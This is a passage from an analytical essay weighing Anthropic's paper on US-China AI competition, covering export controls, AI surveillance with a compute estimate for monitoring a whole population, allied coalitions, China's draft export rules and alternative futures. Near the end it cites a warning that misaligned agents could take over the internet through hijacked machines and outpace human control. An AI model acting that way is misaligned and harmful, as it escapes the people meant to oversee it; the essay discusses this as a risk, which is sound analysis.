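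TikTok could enforce those guidelines because it ran the service. A company that downloads an open-weight model runs it itself and can retrain it, as Perplexity did to remove the censorship from DeepSeek's R1. Chinese rules would therefore spread mainly through the apps and cloud services that Chinese companies operate, and much less through these companies' downloadable models, which have been their greatest success abroad.

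Influence can also come from sources other than technical leadership. *Democracies and Autocracies Compete to Rule the Digital World* (Raustiala, 2024) discusses Anu Bradford's book *Digital Empires*, which names Europe alongside China as a serious rival to American digital power. According to The Korea Times, the European Union has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Its influence comes from its large market, because foreign companies must follow its laws to sell there.

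A country can also lead without writing rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* contrasts Amodei's outline for legislation with a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would outlaw superintelligent AI, so even the Americans who want limits disagree about their purpose. In scenario one, "democracies" agree on how to use their breathing room, but in 2026 the United States has had some and its president opposes using it for binding rules.

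### Repression with fewer people

Dictatorships have always needed people to carry out their orders, which limits their reach. Anthropic argues that AI may remove this limit. A secret police force can read only as many letters as its staff can handle, and officers sometimes warn a neighbor or refuse to shoot. An AI model can read everything at any hour and has no personal ties to the people it monitors.

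The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools that Amodei fears most in the hands of an autocracy: mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, AI advisers on strategy, and swarms of fully autonomous weapons. Surveillance software already exists and does the work of informers and censors. Only the weapons, which are much further from large-scale use, would replace soldiers and riot police, whose refusal to obey has brought down governments.

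In Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring. Anthropic describes the result as repression on a scale that people alone could not achieve. The case shows that the Chinese government will use such tools on a whole population, and that it did not need the world's best language models to do so. Older systems mostly matched faces and searched for keywords, but newer models could also interpret what people say.

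Chip controls would hardly prevent that. Suppose the state wanted a model to read everything that 1.4 billion people say and write, at 20,000 tokens per person per day. Reading takes about two operations per parameter per token, so for a model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token, the daily total is:

2 × 40 billion × 1.4 billion × 20,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the work would need about 65,000 of them. That is less than 5% of the computing power China would have had in April without any smuggled or rented chips. Collecting and transcribing the speech would be a far greater obstacle than computing power. Analyzing video from every camera would take many more chips, but a government that made surveillance a priority could find them.

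A capability lead does not do much to limit repression either. Military power depends on how Chinese AI compares with American AI, but a dissident in Ürümqi is in just as much danger from Chinese AI when American AI is better. In scenario one, Beijing still gets each new capability, 12 to 24 months later. Anthropic's scenario also leaves Chinese companies with "a narrow group of autocracies" as customers, the governments most likely to buy tools of repression.

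Anthropic writes that exported Chinese surveillance technology has already helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent. Ding accepts that AI surveillance is a real concern but thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian rule becoming entrenched around the world. In ChinAI he quotes the internet governance scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare the fear of exported Chinese infrastructure to the old American hope that the internet would spread democracy. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and Yoo and Mueller see no more reason to expect Chinese-style networks to increase repression by governments "that have not already embraced authoritarianism".

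That last condition means both sides could be right. Yoo and Mueller doubt that infrastructure turns a democracy into a dictatorship, while Anthropic claims that exports make existing dictatorships more effective. The harder cases in between are elected governments that are tempted to spy on the opposition but have lacked the staff to do it. Yoo and Mueller were also writing about internet infrastructure, which still needs people to interpret the data it collects. If AI interprets the data instead, the history of the internet is a less reliable guide.

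Elected governments can buy the same tools at home. The Decoder reports that Amodei considers mass surveillance and propaganda against a democracy's own citizens entirely illegitimate, and wants new laws or even a constitutional amendment because existing protections were not designed for what AI can do. Scenario one assumes that democratic governments will respect these limits. Anthropic had reason to be less sure after its dispute with the Pentagon over mass domestic surveillance.

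## The self-reinforcing lead and the futures left out

Scenario one ends with a cycle that is supposed to keep the American lead growing. The lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, so more countries align with it. They enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules. The best researchers move to where the most advanced AI is being built, and the lead grows. Anthropic puts no numbers on any of these steps. Events in 2026 support some of them and count against others.

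### Whether the lead feeds itself

The coalition is growing. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains as part of Pax Silica, an American-led grouping. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. But the American lead was only about half a year at the time, so the signatures don't show that a longer lead would attract more partners. Two of the signatories, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, are also not democracies.

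Better evidence for Anthropic's claim would be countries giving up Chinese alternatives as the lead widens. So far, many are keeping ties with both the US and China. According to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later went to Shanghai to make the country a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. Singapore signed the November declaration and is considering joining the Chinese organization too. The State Department has said that a country cannot be a trusted partner while "substantively engaging" in competing initiatives. If Washington enforces that, these countries' choices will test the claim.

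Allies would also have to make the lead longer, mainly by buying American AI and so paying for more chips. Under the rule that converts compute into months, one extra month of lead requires about 24% more computing power relative to China. If each extra month of lead brings back g further months through new customers and new talent, then:

total gain = initial gain ÷ (1 − g)

The lead keeps growing by itself only if g is at least 1, meaning each extra month of lead would have to attract enough business to pay for 24% more compute. If it paid for 5% more, g would be about 0.23. A five-month gain from tighter controls would then grow to about 6.5 months and stop there, so the cycle could exist but add little to the lead.

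Allies could do more for the lead by enforcing the controls on chipmaking equipment, but they would have to give up much more than they do by signing a declaration. The Netherlands was expected to join the Pax Silica declaration in the same month that its foreign minister was working to stop the MATCH Act.

The evidence on talent supports Anthropic's argument most strongly. Qian reports that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do, and that their shortage of chips leaves researchers less free to test ideas. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. However, the United States already attracts these researchers with a lead of several months. Of the 100 Chinese-born researchers whose careers Qian cites, 87 had stayed, so a longer lead could have kept at most 13 more.

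### Why allies want independence

In June 2026 Washington gave its allies a reason to distrust American AI. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, the people the cycle is supposed to attract. The government later lifted the order.

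European researchers agreed that this was a warning but disagreed on how to respond. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models and chip design. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build models that compete with Mythos. He would instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centers and backed by trade threats. Kutyniok's plan would weaken the cycle by taking customers away from American labs, but Röttger's would not, because it would keep Europe in the American market on better terms.

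A larger lead could make the problem worse. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describe a "Chokepoint World" that closely resembles scenario one. In that world, AI advances fast, American labs block distillation, and chip controls hold. The United States has both the means and the motive to restrict access to its best models, because they are more dangerous and nobody else can supply them. Allies get less access when they need it most. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise them to find a position in the supply chain that gives them leverage, as ASML already does for the Dutch.

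Some of these countries are starting to organize without either superpower. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that 20 countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland, jointly called for measures to control frontier models. The statement is not binding, but its signatories did not organize around the country with the lead, whereas Anthropic assumes that the coalition setting global norms will.

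### Beijing's draft export controls

China responded by proposing export controls of its own. The commerce and science ministries' *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), issued on 16 October, would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal in December. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies.

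ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would require a license to export the weights and core training technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance or use.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount, but four models had more than two trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) mentions a further condition, training on "important data", which would narrow the rule. In *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the law firm Akin considers the rule's scope unsettled.

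The draft would do little to shrink the American lead, because American labs don't need Chinese models to build their own. It could even help American companies abroad by making Chinese models harder to obtain. Beijing seems aware of this drawback, since it exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. A Chinese provider that runs a covered model in its own foreign data center could also get a license automatically. That would favor the Alibaba and Huawei data centers of scenario two over foreign clouds. Beijing would have influence over fewer customers, but that influence would last longer.

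The draft does more to hinder the movement of talent. It covers cases in which the owner of a Chinese technology comes under foreign control. This happened when Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent startup that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new rules, a company would no longer be beyond their reach after moving abroad.

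It is hard to tell whether the draft is retaliation. The commerce ministry cites misuse and the need to keep AI under human control. In *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls the draft a response to Western sovereignty requirements. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) that it was only a matter of time before Washington responded with restrictions of its own. A month later, the American rule on remote access took effect. In scenario one, China's chipmakers struggle, but the Chinese government never retaliates.

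### How Chinese readers responded

The state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily replied to the paper in June with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*. The article argues that Anthropic has commercial motives and wants to make its own technology look superior, weaken its competitors and gain sales abroad. It also points out that Anthropic's models cost dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. Anthropic does have a financial interest, but the article does not address the merits of the proposals and offers no evidence on how far Chinese labs depend on American chips or distillation.

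Researchers' reaction may matter more, because the cycle depends on them wanting to work in America. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote on his blog that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared that outcome to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. He said he had stayed at DeepSeek because it makes powerful AI cheap and open to everyone. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, found that comments on the sites where Chinese engineers gather were overwhelmingly supportive. She concludes that the Chinese who know American AI researchers best are starting to see them as motivated only by anti-Chinese ideology.

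Blog comments are a poor guide to where people will work, and an eightfold pay difference can outweigh a lot of resentment. But more than a third of America's top AI researchers come from China. If even a tenth of them left, the United States would lose about 3.6% of its top researchers, and some of those who left would take their knowledge to Chinese labs.

### Four worlds instead of two

Anthropic's two scenarios differ both in the size of the American lead and in which country adopts AI faster. Varying these separately gives four possible futures.

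| | The US adopts AI faster | China adopts AI faster |
|---|---|---|
| Large American lead (12 to 24 months) | Scenario one | Omitted: America has the best models but makes less use of AI |
| Small American lead (a few months) | Omitted: the models are similar, but America makes more use of them | Scenario two |

In scenario two, China adopts AI faster than America despite having worse models, because Beijing pushes adoption harder. This weakens one reply Anthropic could make, that the futures it leaves out are unlikely because capability drives adoption. If government policy can outweigh a capability lead of a few months, it might outweigh a larger one, and companies might also adopt AI quickly without a large national lead.

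America could have a large lead in 2028 while China adopts AI faster. In this scenario, American models are a year or more ahead, but only selected partners and some government agencies can use the newest ones, and most American hospitals and manufacturers are still running trials. China is already using older models in factories, vehicles, clinics and government offices. Bauschard describes a similar split, in which an American model solves the hardest mathematical problem but more people use China's system.

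According to the calculation based on Korinek's model, if American use of AI stalled at 30% of suitable tasks, China could be 12 months behind and still get the same economic gain by using AI for 38% of them. America would then have lost much of the benefit even though chip controls had worked as intended. China's main obstacle would be that serving so many users also takes chips, although smaller models can run on the cheaper chips in cars and robots.

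*A small lead with faster American adoption.* Jeffrey Ding, who has written about China's "diffusion deficit," is the best advocate for this future. In 2028 Chinese labs match each American model within about four months, but most Chinese businesses have not reorganized their work to use AI. American insurers, hospitals and army depots have done so, and some of their agents run on downloaded Chinese models. Faster adoption gives the United States a large economic advantage despite its small lead in capability.

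American infrastructure, however, would be about as exposed to hacking as in scenario two, because a hacking unit needs one good model and some skilled people, whether or not Chinese insurers use AI. This world is probably the closest of the four to December 2026, when the lead is six or seven months and the indirect evidence on adoption favors the United States.

Winter-Levy uses a different grid, based on the speed of AI progress and the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. Half of it covers slow progress, which Anthropic rules out by assuming that transformative AI arrives by 2028. In ChinAI, Ding mocks that date as always two years away. AI has progressed fast enough since May to make Anthropic's date look more plausible than it did when Ding wrote, but his point about slow diffusion would still apply if the technology arrived by 2028.

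### Futures outside the grid

In all four worlds, controls determine the size of the lead, and the two governments keep competing and control their AI. Dropping each of these assumptions gives a different future.

**China catches up despite tight controls.** The controls could speed up China's own chip industry. In ChinAI, Ding expects this risk to matter most if AI takes a decade or more to have its effect, so even he is not predicting it for 2028. China could catch up faster through a breakthrough in algorithms. If America had 14 times as much compute, Chinese labs would need methods 14 times as efficient as the American ones to match them, and would have to keep those methods secret. Until now they have published so much that American labs could copy their best ideas. China's draft export controls cover unpublished architecture designs and training methods, so a Chinese breakthrough might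 stay in China for longer. This future is unlikely by 2028, but it would be the worst outcome for Anthropic's strategy, because Washington would have accepted all the drawbacks of the controls without gaining a lead.

**The two governments make an agreement that each can check.** *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by the law and philosophy scholars Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, argues for this most directly. In this version of 2028, both countries limit how fast they develop the most dangerous capabilities, inspectors work inside the leading labs, and chips report large training runs. Anthropic has already promised to admit outside evaluators, whom Amodei likens to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Beijing and Washington would each have to accept such evaluators in their own country's labs.

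The governments have taken small steps in this direction. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Promises like these are easy to make partly because they are hard to check. A foreign inspector examining a drone cannot tell whether an officer will approve its next target. A limit on training would be easier to verify, since a large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but it would also require both sides to give up far more.

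Anthropic's two scenarios leave out a future in which America leads and the main danger is AI that no government controls. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave a reason to take this future seriously when he wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. That would be between March and September 2027, before the year the scenarios describe. The agents could come from the leading lab, without any involvement from China.

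This future also reveals a conflict in Anthropic's own case. In May the company said the American lead would grow partly because models help build their successors. In September Amodei named the same process as his first concern, because it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. Scenario one assumes that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, and Bauschard asks why anyone should assume this.

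### Whether Anthropic offers a false choice

Ding accuses Anthropic of a false dichotomy in which people must either support its leadership or accept authoritarian rule. The paper's position is milder than that. Anthropic calls both scenarios hypothetical, denies that the competition has a finish line, and supports talks on safety with Chinese experts. It also concedes that faster adoption could outweigh weaker models, which is the idea behind two of the four worlds. Ding writes that sketching more likely alternatives would be useful, but he doesn't sketch any.

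Two illustrative scenarios are enough if the same policies also make sense in the futures the scenarios leave out. Anthropic's first two policies, controls on compute and on distillation, only partly meet that condition.

| Future | What the controls would do | What would matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Large lead, China adopts faster | Create a lead that America underuses | Adoption at home |
| Small lead, US adopts faster | Delay Chinese hacking tools somewhat | Faster software repairs |
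| China catches up anyway | Fail, and make cooperation harder | Defenses against an equal opponent |
| Agreement with checks | Give Washington something to trade | Willingness to relax them, and inspections |
| AI that no government controls | Buy time, if American labs slow down | Safety research |

The controls do some good in most of these futures, so someone who rejects Anthropic's two scenarios could still support the controls. But in every row something else matters more, and none of those things is among Anthropic's three recommendations.

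The disclaimers therefore answer Ding's criticism as it applies to Anthropic's beliefs, but not to its argument. The introduction says scenario two comes about because America "has chosen not to act", and the recommendations are meant "to ensure we land in scenario one". A reader would conclude that acting leads to scenario one and not acting leads to scenario two. But Washington has acted since May, with the rule on remote access and the bills now before Congress, and all five futures in the table are still possible.
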